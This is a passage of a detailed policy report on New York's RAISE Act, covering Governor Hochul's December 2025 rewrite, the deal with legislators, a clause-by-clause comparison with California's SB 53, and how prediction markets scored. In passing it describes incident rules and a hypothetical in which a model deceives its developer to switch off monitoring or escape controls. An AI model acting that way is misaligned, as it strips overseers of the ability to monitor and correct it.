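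They did know of similar standoffs that had ended in a veto. Hochul had twice proposed sweeping late changes to the Grieving Families Act, a bill to let families sue for emotional damages after a wrongful death, and then refused to negotiate further. Each time, the legislature rejected the changes and she vetoed the bill. In 2024 she was willing to sign a bill letting people with felony convictions serve on juries if it excluded those convicted of the most serious crimes. Its supporters refused, and she vetoed it too.

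The RAISE Act's supporters also seemed to have little to lose by refusing the offer. Bragg and Mellins found that lawmakers often accept an amendment over a veto because they can still say that their bill became law. But if the sponsors agreed with Lapowsky's source that a copy of SB 53 was little better than a veto, a threat to let the bill die was credible. People on the legislature's side could also benefit from making that threat to reporters while still seeking a better offer, which was a good reason not to read City & State's report as a forecast of an 80% or 90% chance of a veto.

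## What did Governor Hochul do in December 2025, and why?

Hochul received the June bill on 9 December 2025 and proposed replacing all of it with California's language. She signed it ten days later, after agreeing to strengthen her proposal in a few places. She said she wanted changes because the June bill was not specific enough. That explains some of her changes, but a wish to match California explains nearly all of them. It is much harder to tell whether she wanted to match California for its own sake or because the industry had asked her to.

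### From delivery to signature

The ten days started only when the bill was delivered to Hochul, which was on Tuesday 9 December according to the legislature's action history, reproduced by both PRIA and Open States' *S 6953*. A source told Axios the same start date, and Lapowsky gave the deadline as the 20th. City & State, in an article that Route Fifty also ran, reported that Hochul called up the bill on Monday 8 December and had until the 19th. She may well have asked for the bill that Monday and received it the next day.

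That same Tuesday, according to the source who spoke to Axios, Hochul sent the legislature her "redline", a copy of the bill with her changes marked. The plan was public by Thursday the 11th, the day President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

Legislators took the redline as a final offer. "The message has been very clear: Take it or leave it," one of Lapowsky's sources said. City & State, which had obtained the draft, was told there had been little or no discussion of a compromise since it arrived. The sponsors would not comment on the talks but kept defending the June bill in public, with Gounardes comparing it to "putting seatbelts in a Lamborghini".

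Bores, Gounardes and Hochul reached a deal the following week, according to a statement Bores made on the day of the signing, which Axios reported. On Friday, December 19, Hochul signed the June bill as chapter 699 of the laws of 2025. The law firm Davis Polk describes the later passage of the agreed amendments as a condition of her approval, though the condition was political rather than legal.

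### What each side got

The table compares the June bill, Hochul's opening proposal and the deal. The last column is based on the New York State Senate's copy of A9449, the Assembly bill that put the deal into legal language.

| | June bill | Governor's rewrite | Deal of 19 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
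| Ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Special rule for distilled models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the deadline | Reasonable belief that an incident has happened | A definite incident | Reasonable belief that an incident has happened |
| Safety framework | Detailed description of reasonable protections | How the company "approaches" risks | "In detail", how the company "handles" risks |
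| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul's rewrite kept the outline of the June bill. Large developers would still have had to publish a safety framework and review it every year, and the state could still have fined them. But it dropped the parts the sponsors valued most. One of Lapowsky's sources was angriest about losing the distillation rule, which was meant to catch companies like DeepSeek. "They just let China off the hook," the source said. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) pointed out that the revenue test has a similar effect, since Chinese AI companies generally have lower revenues.

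The legislators' clearest win was the 72-hour deadline, but it achieves less than it appears to because it now applies to fewer events. Under the June bill, the theft of a model's weights could trigger a report if there was demonstrable evidence that the risk of critical harm had increased. Under A9449, the theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Lapowsky described the rewrite as requiring reports only after harm has occurred, which is also nearly right for A9449. The exception is that a developer must report, even if nobody has been hurt, when a model deceives the developer in order to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

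The ban on deployment did not come back. City & State wrote that developers would only have to give a warning as part of their safety plan, which slightly understates what A9449 requires. A large developer must explain in its framework how it uses its risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model. It must also follow the framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. A company that promised to hold back models above some level of danger would therefore break the law by releasing one. But the company chooses the level, and under the June bill the attorney general could have argued that the choice itself was unreasonable. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, notes that the bill also lost its requirement that developers publish the safety plan before they release a model.

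The third thing legislators obtained was a new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers. The June bill had no such office and relied on existing agencies, chiefly the attorney general's office. The new office can write regulations and charge large developers for its costs. Those developers must file a statement naming their main owners, and the office must publish a yearly report from 2028. Gounardes cited the office when he told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country".

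The new office in the Department of Financial Services may have been an easy concession for Hochul. It gave the sponsors something California didn't have. It also gave her administration a role in enforcing the law, because the governor appoints the department's head, while the attorney general is elected separately.

Hochul's choice of starting text probably mattered more than any single concession. With SB 53 as the base, legislators had to win back each provision they wanted from the June bill, whereas editing that bill would have required Hochul to argue for each cut. She also opened with the full rewrite when only ten days remained, which left little time to go through what was missing.

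Hochul compromised within about a week, so "take it or leave it" turned out to be wrong. She may have been bluffing, or she may have meant it on December 9 and changed her mind. Trump's order gave her a reason to change it, because a veto a few days later would have looked like obedience to him. On the day of the signing, she wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". That is some evidence that the order influenced her, but she could have written the same thing if she had planned to compromise all along.

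### Did the June bill lack "adequate specificity"?

New York governors can explain their reasons for signing a bill in a short approval memorandum. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the one for the RAISE Act, in which Hochul wrote that the June bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She added that she and the legislature had agreed on "certain clarifications". These changes involved repealing the bill's whole text.

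Her complaint has some merit. The June bill relied on words such as "reasonable" and "appropriately", and it banned deployment that posed an "unreasonable" risk without specifying what level of risk was unreasonable. A9449 lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, from the thresholds a company uses for dangerous capabilities to how it secures unreleased model weights. A company's lawyers could check a draft against that list much more easily.

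Vagueness can't explain the rest of the rewrite, though. The June bill already gave exact figures for its penalties, its 72-hour deadline, and the $5 million compute threshold in its rule on distilled models. Hochul could argue that revenue is easier to verify than training cost, especially for a company that owns its chips. But someone who only wanted a clearer bill could have defined its vague terms without changing the fines.

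The memorandum is also an unreliable account of what the two sides had agreed. In it, Hochul wrote that the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Under A9449, they can also start earlier, when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The sponsors described the deal the same way in the New York State Senate's announcement.

A longer extract in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) contains another promise to developers. If an outside party has modified a model, the original developer may describe the limits of its knowledge in its incident report. This partly answers the trade groups' complaint that the bill would hold developers responsible for things they could not control. A9449's reporting section has no such sentence, although another section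 lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

### Did Hochul want one standard for both states?

Hochul's second reason was the "unified benchmark" with California that she announced on the day of the signing. In her office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she tied it to the federal government's failure to make its own rules. Wanting a single standard explains the rewrite much better than the complaint about specificity does, because the lower fines, the revenue test, the 15 days and the missing rule on distillation all follow directly from copying SB 53.

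Hochul complained about differing state rules on 10 September, before Newsom signed SB 53 and three months before she sent her redline. So she didn't invent the concern in December to justify a decision made for other reasons, although she may have found it convenient.

Hochul was willing to give up some uniformity with California's law in the deal, so a perfect match was not her only concern. New York got a much shorter reporting deadline than California's 15 days and an office with its own filings and fees. Neither forces a company to break a California rule, so she could still call the result a common benchmark.

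### Did lobbying, the super PAC or her re-election move her?

The American Innovators Network ran the best-documented campaign against the bill, with over $250,000 in lobbying contracts and over $100,000 in digital advertising. According to Transformer, almost $60,000 of the advertising money went to Google. Facebook received between $57,000 and $70,000 by early August for ads it showed about two million times. One contract, with the firm J Strategies, promised "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters and running online petitions. The lobbying and advertising sums may partly overlap, since Transformer put the total at "at least $300,000". On the day of the signing, the bill's sponsors claimed that their opponents had spent "millions". That could be true if it includes other companies and groups, but the spending Transformer documented for this one group is far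 lower.

These sums show only how hard the group tried. Axios's report on the signing is better evidence that it succeeded. Axios credited technology and AI lobbyists with negotiating changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, and said they had argued that companies needed the certainty of uniform state rules. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC made the same argument publicly during the stalemate, telling City & State that if New York followed California's framework, "then we've just created a national standard". Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) thanked Hochul for her leadership.

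Lobbying and the wish for one standard are therefore largely compatible explanations. Hochul would have sent the legislature the same draft whether lobbyists persuaded her that uniform rules were better, pressured her into accepting them, or asked for something she already wanted.

Hochul used California's language even where Tech:NYC reportedly preferred the June bill's, which is slight evidence that she was following her own preference. If she had simply been taking requests from the local industry, she would probably have kept the June bill's wording in those passages. But Lapowsky's sources for this were anonymous and disliked the rewrite, Tech:NYC declined to comment, and other companies may have asked for the full California text. The industry also lost on at least one point it cared about. Berman and Oberfield described strong efforts to extend the reporting deadline to as many as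 15 days, and Hochul gave up on that in the final week.

One of the people who had read Hochul's redline told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." The super PAC, Leading the Future, began running an advertisement against Bores and the RAISE Act that same week. Because Bores's primary was still many months away, Lapowsky thought the group might also have been trying to influence Hochul.

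That may be right about what the group wanted, but it is weak evidence about Hochul, because the source had seen her draft and was guessing at her motives. The advertisement is an unlikely cause, since she sent the draft on the Tuesday of the week the advertisement first ran. But she could have feared the group's money before then. The group had pledged $100 million to keep candidates like Bores out of Congress, and Hochul faced re-election in 2026. City & State raised the possibility that unhappy technology billionaires would turn on her next. This gave her a motive for caution, but nobody who spoke to City & State or Lapowsky claimed to have heard her or her staff mention it.

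Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions" and that the governor judges legislation on its merits. Any governor's office would have said so, and the denial doesn't fully address the source's suspicion, because a super PAC that attacked Hochul would be spending money against her, not donating to her.

The only fundraiser that Lapowsky reported was held by the bill's sponsor, Bores. It had recently brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, about as much as the American Innovators Network's lobbying contracts were worth. Hochul then proposed to strike out every word of his bill, so the money clearly did not secure the June text. It may have helped get Hochul to listen to him in the final week, but she would presumably have listened to the sponsor of a major bill anyway.

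Her other decisions that month don't settle the matter either. JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill* reports that she signed four AI bills within two weeks, including the RAISE Act. Two of the others cover AI-generated people in advertising and the commercial use of dead people's likenesses. She was evidently willing to regulate AI in an election year. But those two laws mainly affect advertisers and entertainment companies, so signing them did not risk a fight with the investors behind Leading the Future.

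Her re-election campaign could have pushed her in either direction. Technology donors could finance attacks on her if she signed a strict law, but a veto would have angered legislators and the labor groups that backed the bill, which most New Yorkers supported. Signing a weaker bill that the sponsors could still celebrate was the safest choice politically, but it also would have made sense if she simply thought California had written the better law. Determining whether politics or policy motivated her would take evidence from inside her office, such as dated drafts or notes of meetings with lobbyists, that showed what her staff intended before the industry made its case.

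## How close is the amended law to California's SB 53?

The amended law mostly copies SB 53's text, replacing California's agencies with New York's. It defines all twelve of SB 53's terms in nearly the same way and requires safety frameworks to cover the same ten subjects. Most of New York's changes make its law stricter. Companies have less time to report an incident and face higher fines for repeat violations, and a state office can write further rules and charge companies for its costs. The main exception is that New York's law lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

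### How the legislature replaced the June bill

Lawmakers introduced A9449, the Assembly version of the agreed changes, the day before the 2026 session opened, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Gounardes introduced its Senate companion, S8828, on 8 January. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), the Senate passed S8828 on 28 January by 58 votes to 1. The June bill had passed by the same margin. The Assembly passed S8828 on 11 March. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* shows that the bill reached Hochul on 20 March and that she signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

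She signed the amendment too late to keep the June bill from taking effect. The *2025 end of session report* gives the bill's effective date as 19 March 2026, so on paper its ban on deployment and $10 million fines were in force for eight days. This probably made no practical difference, since both houses had already passed the replacement. S8828 moved the starting date to 1 January 2027, when the new text takes over, so the June text should never apply again.

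S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the whole article that the June bill had added to the General Business Law. Its opening findings clearly show that the new article is based on SB 53. In the copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislature declared that its state was leading the world in AI, thanks partly to its "remarkable public and private universities". New York's legislature declared the same of New York. It also kept wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI, but changed "climate science" to "climate modeling" and left out California's finding on the value of whistleblower protections.

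The copying left at least one incorrect cross-reference. Both laws require large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their own use of their models. California put this duty in its transparency section, and New York moved it to its reporting section. But the New York clause that shields those summaries from public-records requests still refers to the transparency section. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature intended.

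| | June bill | SB 53 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same as SB 53 |
| Company with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates | Same as SB 53 |
| Other developers of frontier models | No duties | Transparency reports, incident reports, no misleading statements about risk | Same duties, shorter deadline for incidents |
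| Deaths or serious injuries in the harm threshold | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Safety framework | Reasonable protections, with testing in detail | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| Transparency report with each new model | None | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on deploying risky models | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | None |
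| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| What starts the main deadline | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief |
| Distilled models | Frontier models if they cost over $5 million in compute | No special rule | No special rule |
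| Whistleblowers | No provision | Protection for staff who work on safety risks | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| State's power to write rules | None | Only to accept federal reporting rules instead of its own | Broad |
| Registration and fees | None | None | Both, for large frontier developers |
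| Exemptions | Academic research at accredited universities | Conflicts with federal contracts | Academic research at universities in New York; the Empire AI consortium |
| Start | Ninetieth day after becoming law | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### What New York took from California

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* calls the outcome "a remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", meaning that California's rules spread to other states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a smaller change. It lists new tests for who counts as a large developer, lower fines and a later start, and considers the core transparency requirements "largely intact". That description is fair as an outline, because large companies still have to publish a safety document and report incidents. But the ban on deployment and the rule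 on distilled models are gone, and hardly any of the surviving duties kept their wording.

The $500 million revenue test probably makes little difference to the best-known developers, which would pass either test. It matters more for a laboratory without revenue and for a small laboratory inside a large group. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a subsidiary that earns nothing can still be a large frontier developer. The test uses the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 takes on the heavier duties in January 2028.

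New York also adopted California's narrower definition of "deploy". The June bill's definition included a company's own use of a model, so a company would have needed a safety protocol before using one internally. Under SB 53 and the amended law, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to someone else. Both laws cover internal use separately, by requiring a large frontier developer's framework to explain how the company reviews safety measures before using a model extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk that the model will get around the company's oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

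The two laws have nearly identical requirements for the safety framework. New York's law uses "handles" where California's uses "approaches." Gluck, who updated her comparison of the laws in January 2026, thinks this difference may have no practical effect, although "handles" could suggest that New York expects companies to say more about day-to-day practice. Neither law requires particular tests. A company must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but one that uses none could presumably say so and comply.

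New York gave up several useful requirements in exchange for California's longer list of subjects. Companies no longer have to name senior staff responsible for compliance, or record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The June bill also let the attorney general see a safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required, and the amended law has no equivalent right. A company may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years, presumably in case an investigator demands it.

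### Where copying California widened the law

The minimum number of casualties in the harm threshold fell from 100 to 51. Gluck's "50+" is slightly off, because both laws require more than 50. The threshold is now broader, but it has less force than in the June bill, where an unreasonable risk of critical harm was a reason not to release a model. In the amended law, the threshold mainly determines which risks a company has to write about and which incidents it has to report.

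Other parts of the definition became narrower. The June bill included a broad range of crimes that a model might commit unsupervised, but the amended law limits these to cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. An AI system that burned down a billion dollars' worth of empty buildings could have met the June definition by committing arson. Under the amended law, a prosecutor would have to show that the act was also, for instance, a cyberattack, or that the model had evaded someone's control, which the amendments added as a separate way to meet the definition.

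The harm must also come from a single incident, so many small frauds might not count as a catastrophic risk. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, and neither law covers risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. But the amended law dropped the June bill's conditions for harm that a person inflicts with a model's help, and Gluck thinks the standard that replaced them is broader.

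Transparency reports are a clearer gain, since the June bill required none. Now every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish one when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the industry often calls such reports model cards. Both laws let companies that already publish model cards add the missing items to them.

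The amended law also broadens the rule against misleading statements. The June bill applied to false statements and omissions that a company knowingly made in or about its required documents. The amended law applies to any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models, so a statement in an interview or blog post could violate it. A company has a defense if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

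Dropping the cost test may matter more in future than it does now. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, so the model would meet both of the June bill's tests. If the price per operation halved, the same training would cost $70 million, and the model would no longer count as a frontier model under the June bill, though it still would under the amended law. Cooley adds that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total number of operations, so later training can bring a model over the threshold even if the original run did not.

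### What still differs

The best-known difference is the reporting deadline, which is shorter in New York. Both laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, so an event that counts in one state also counts in the other. Both also require a company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The June bill had no such rule.

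Most comparisons leave out some smaller differences in reporting. In California, a large frontier developer can submit its summaries of internal risk on another reasonable schedule, instead of every three months, by telling the state in writing. In New York, the state office has to agree to the new schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* advises companies to consider asking for a slower schedule.

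Both states can also let companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's own. Cooley describes New York's version as mirroring California's, but only New York requires companies that choose this option to send copies of their federal reports to the state. The option is hypothetical for now, since Davis Polk found that no such federal standard existed when Hochul signed the final law.

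**Rulemaking.** The power to write rules could eventually matter more than any of these differences. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports there, can adopt rules only to recognize federal standards. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt whatever rules it needs to carry out the law, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The statute's examples include follow-up information after an incident and sending safety frameworks to the office. The office could therefore restore the June bill's duty to give the state a copy of the safety document. It probably could not restore the ban on deployment, because a rule has to implement the law, which contains no such ban.

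The office also couldn't easily change who is covered, because the thresholds are in the statute. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, and Gluck thinks New York's law lacks this kind of adaptability, which is a little harsh. New York's office must include any changes it recommends to the law in its yearly report from 2028, although the statute doesn't single out the definitions. In both states, only the legislature can make the recommended changes.

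**Registration and fees.** A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This is the amended law's one condition for operating a frontier model, and it is unrelated to danger. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company only has to list owners of at least 50%, and most have no such owner.

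Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes. The office publishes a list of those that have filed. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid assessment. The statute calls the assessments "pro rata shares" of the costs but does not specify whether companies pay in proportion to revenue, computing power or something else.

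**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

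The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, so an employee in a New York office may have to rely on the state's general labor law. Cooley writes that the 2026 amendments removed whistleblower protections and yearly audits, but the legislature had already dropped both before it passed the bill in June. Cooley's comparison also gives the definition of a large developer from the bill's first print, so Cooley seems to have used that version by mistake.

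The June bill exempted academic research at any accredited university, but the amended law exempts it only at accredited colleges and universities in New York State. A university elsewhere that trained a frontier model and made it available in New York would now fall under the law, though few universities could afford to. The amended law also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. SB 53 has no academic exemption, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The first print of New York's bill included that exception, but the amended law does not. The difference might matter to companies with federal defense contracts.

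New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such explicit limit, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume state laws don't apply outside California. The difference is unlikely to matter for a model that anyone can use online.

### How large are the fines?

Published summaries disagree about New York's penalties. California has a flat cap of $1 million per violation. Hochul initially proposed the same cap for New York, but the final law allows up to $3 million for later violations. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote of the amendments that fines start at $1 million, which makes the figure sound like a minimum. Gluck's table gives the correct $3 million maximum, but a note at the end of the same document gives $2 million.

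Under section 1427 of the amended law, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. If a company failed to report three separate incidents, its maximum penalty would be $7 million in New York, compared with $3 million in California and $70 million under the June version of New York's bill. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $7 million is 1.4% of a year's revenue.

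Gluck also lists court orders among New York's remedies. The June bill let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to stop a violation, but section 1427 of the amended law mentions only monetary remedies. The attorney general may still be able to get such an order under other state laws, which the amended law leaves in place.

The penalties in both states apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about risk, but neither law sets a fine for violations. Davis Polk noted this gap for misleading statements, and it also exists for the other two duties.

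### Three cases

Suppose a laboratory with no revenue spent $150 million on compute for the final training run of one model, which took more than 10^26 operations. Under the June bill, the laboratory would have been a large developer subject to every duty in the bill, including the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, with fines starting at up to $10 million. If it had instead trained two models at $75 million each, neither would have passed the $100 million cost test, and the bill would not have applied.

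Under SB 53 and the amended law, how the laboratory divided the money doesn't matter as long as at least one model passed 10^26 operations. The laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one, unless it belongs to a group with more than $500 million in revenue. It needs no safety framework, and in New York it doesn't register or pay fees. It has to publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. If it releases none, as may well be the case for a laboratory with no revenue, its main remaining duty is to report incidents, and neither state could fine it for failing to do so. In California, its safety staff could still sue if it punished them for raising concerns.

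The revenue threshold causes the largest loss of coverage in the move from the June bill to California's text. A laboratory could build and use one of the world's most capable models, and the RAISE Act would give New York no express power to fine it until its revenue, or that of the group it belongs to, passed the threshold.

If a company that was already a large developer had distilled a frontier model into a smaller one for $6 million, the June bill would have treated the smaller model as a frontier model, because it cost more than $5 million. The company would have needed a safety protocol for it and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. A startup that had trained nothing else would have had no duties for the same model.

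SB 53 and the amended law have no distillation rule, so the small model counts as a frontier model only if it passes 10^26 operations itself. At the chip prices assumed above, $6 million buys about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of the threshold. The model is therefore almost certainly not a frontier model, regardless of who made it or how capable it is. There may be an exception if a company starts from a cut-down copy of the large model's weights, because the attorney general could argue that the small model is a modification of the large one and that the compute for the original training counts too. Neither law addresses this directly.

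California still covers the small model in a limited way, through two provisions that New York left out. Its whistleblower section applies to risks from any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of any size, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. An employee who warned that the distilled model could help someone make a biological weapon could therefore be protected in California. SB 53 also encourages, but does not require, companies to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold.

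Suppose that at 10 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, staff at a large frontier developer confirm that a model deceived them in order to switch off monitoring during ordinary internal work. Nobody has been hurt, but the episode shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher than the company thought. This would probably count as an incident under all three texts.

| | June bill | SB 53 | Amended law |
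|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 4 March, 10 a.m. | 16 March | 4 March, 10 a.m. |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 4 March, 10 a.m. | 2 March, 10 a.m. | 2 March, 10 a.m. |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The dates change if the company had good reason to suspect the incident earlier. Suppose its engineers had seen enough by 10 a.m. on Friday 26 February to reasonably believe that the model had deceived them, then spent the weekend making sure. In New York, the 72 hours would run out at 10 a.m. on Monday, just as they confirmed it. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on Monday and still had until 16 March.

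The company might try a similar argument in New York, because the amended law gives it 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred "or" from having grounds for a reasonable belief that one has. But if it could choose the later date, the words about reasonable belief would have no effect, and courts usually avoid reading a law that way. A cautious company would file a short report on Monday morning and amend it later, which both states allow.

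## How well did the forecasts do, and was the signed law still the same bill?

Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would soon replace its text. Anyone scoring forecasts about the act therefore has to decide whether the signed text or the replacement counts. Eric Neyman, who created the larger of the two prediction markets, had to make that decision for his market and took three weeks to do so.

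### Neyman's ruling

Under Neyman's rules on Manifold, a weakened RAISE Act would count, but not a "fundamentally different bill". He thought an AI bill in Texas had changed that much. He apologized that the distinction wasn't clear-cut and said he suspected it would never matter.

On 6 December he said the bill would become a different one only if what it did changed completely. Five days later he ruled that a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 would not count.

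These two statements are hard to reconcile. SB 53 and the June bill both make large developers publish a safety document and report incidents, and both let the attorney general seek fines. By the standard of 6 December, a copy of SB 53 looks like a weakened RAISE Act, and it is a different bill only if the wording matters more than what the law does.

The 19 December deal made the question harder because it kept most, but not all, of Hochul's rewrite. One trader quoted Axios's report that the sponsors had won some changes, and concluded that this was "not a near-verbatim replacement". Neyman thought the answer was unclear because, as he understood it, the signed bill had little overlap with the original. He asked other traders for arguments, sold his position so that he would have no stake in the answer, and said he would stop trading in the market. He had held "no" shares, which he sold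 for 18,235 mana, so he had apparently been betting against the bill becoming law.

In early January he proposed giving Claude 4.5 Opus and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro his rules, the bill as it stood when he opened the market, and the final version. If their answers differed, he would poll his colleagues. Both answers were that the bill had become law, so he resolved the market that way on 9 January.

That was probably the right result, but there was a simpler argument for it. The market was about what stage the bill would reach by 1 January 2026. By then Hochul had signed the June bill unchanged, and lawmakers had not yet introduced the replacement. Neyman's remark about the lack of overlap was true of the deal, but not of the text Hochul signed.

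That argument is too literal for someone who wanted to know whether New York would keep the law its legislators had voted for. Comparing the texts makes more sense for that purpose, but the answer was less clear-cut than the models' agreement suggests. The market's description mentioned whistleblower protections, which the legislature cut on 9 June 2025, so the models probably compared the final text with a version even tougher than the June bill. Their agreement is also weak evidence because both used the same documents and the same vague rule.

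There was a reasonable case for the opposite ruling. San Francisco Public Press (2026) counted 455 lines in the amendment, more than twice the length of the law it replaced, and found that the provisions New York took from California matched the original by about 95%. But the 95% figure leaves out what New York added, which distinguished the deal from Hochul's first offer.

The second market avoided all this because it depended only on whether the governor signed by 31 December. It resolved to "yes" on Manifold on 4 January without dispute.

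### How the forecasts scored

A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happened, a price of 63% scores (1 − 0.63)², or 0.137. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The last column shows how the prices in Neyman's market would have scored if he had ruled that the signed law was a different bill.

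| Forecast that the bill would become law | Probability | Score | Score under the opposite ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, Neyman's market, 2 August | 63% | 0.137 | 0.397 |
| Neyman's market, 8 December | 80% | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| Manifold, second market, 15 December | 49% | 0.260 | Not affected |
| Manifold, Neyman's market, 16 December | 43% | 0.325 | 0.185 |
| Good Judgment Open, undated | 58.8% | 0.170 | Not affected |
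| Good Judgment Open, a day earlier | 31.1% | 0.474 | Not affected |

The market's 80% price was the best forecast. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* reported it with a note that the market would still count a substantially weakened bill. Readers who relied on that note would not have expected the exception Neyman made two or three days later for a copy of SB 53.

The mid-December prices scored worse than a 50% forecast would have, even though traders knew more by then. Under the opposite ruling, the ranking of prices in Neyman's market would have reversed, with 43% scoring best and 80% worst. The Good Judgment Open score also depends heavily on timing, and forecasters there may already have heard about the deal when they reached 58.8%.

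These scores are very weak evidence of anyone's skill. Suppose the true chance of the bill becoming law was 60%. Over many such bills, a forecaster who says 60% will average a score of 0.24, and one who says 80% will average 0.28, which is worse. But on a single bill, the one who says 80% has a 60% chance of getting the better score, because they score better if the bill becomes law.

Taking more readings doesn't solve this, because they all concern the same signature. Someone who checked Neyman's market every day in December would have 31 scores but only one outcome. The prices also weren't independent, since everyone was following the same few news reports. Testing whether these traders were good at forecasting state legislation would require their prices on dozens of unrelated bills.

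The o3-pro forecast from June can be tested in slightly more detail because it separated the signature from the text. It gave the bill a 65% chance of becoming law unchanged, a 15% chance of becoming law with chapter amendments, and so a 20% chance of not becoming law. The model was right that Hochul would sign, and its total of 80% for becoming law scores 0.040, as good as the best market price. But it was badly wrong about the text, which was amended. Across the three outcomes, the squared gaps are 0.65², 0.85² and 0.20², which add up to 1.185 on a scale from 0 to 2, worse than the 0.667 from giving each outcome a one-third chance.

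The people close to the negotiations who spoke to Transformer in October gave no probabilities from which to calculate a Brier score, but they predicted the law's text better. Of the provisions they feared would be lost, the ban on deployment and the requirement for reasonable protections disappeared, and legislators saved only the requirement for detailed descriptions. MultiState also got the direction right, but its forecast that the two states' laws "could potentially" become more aligned would have been hard to prove wrong.

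### Did the December fall reflect a likely veto?

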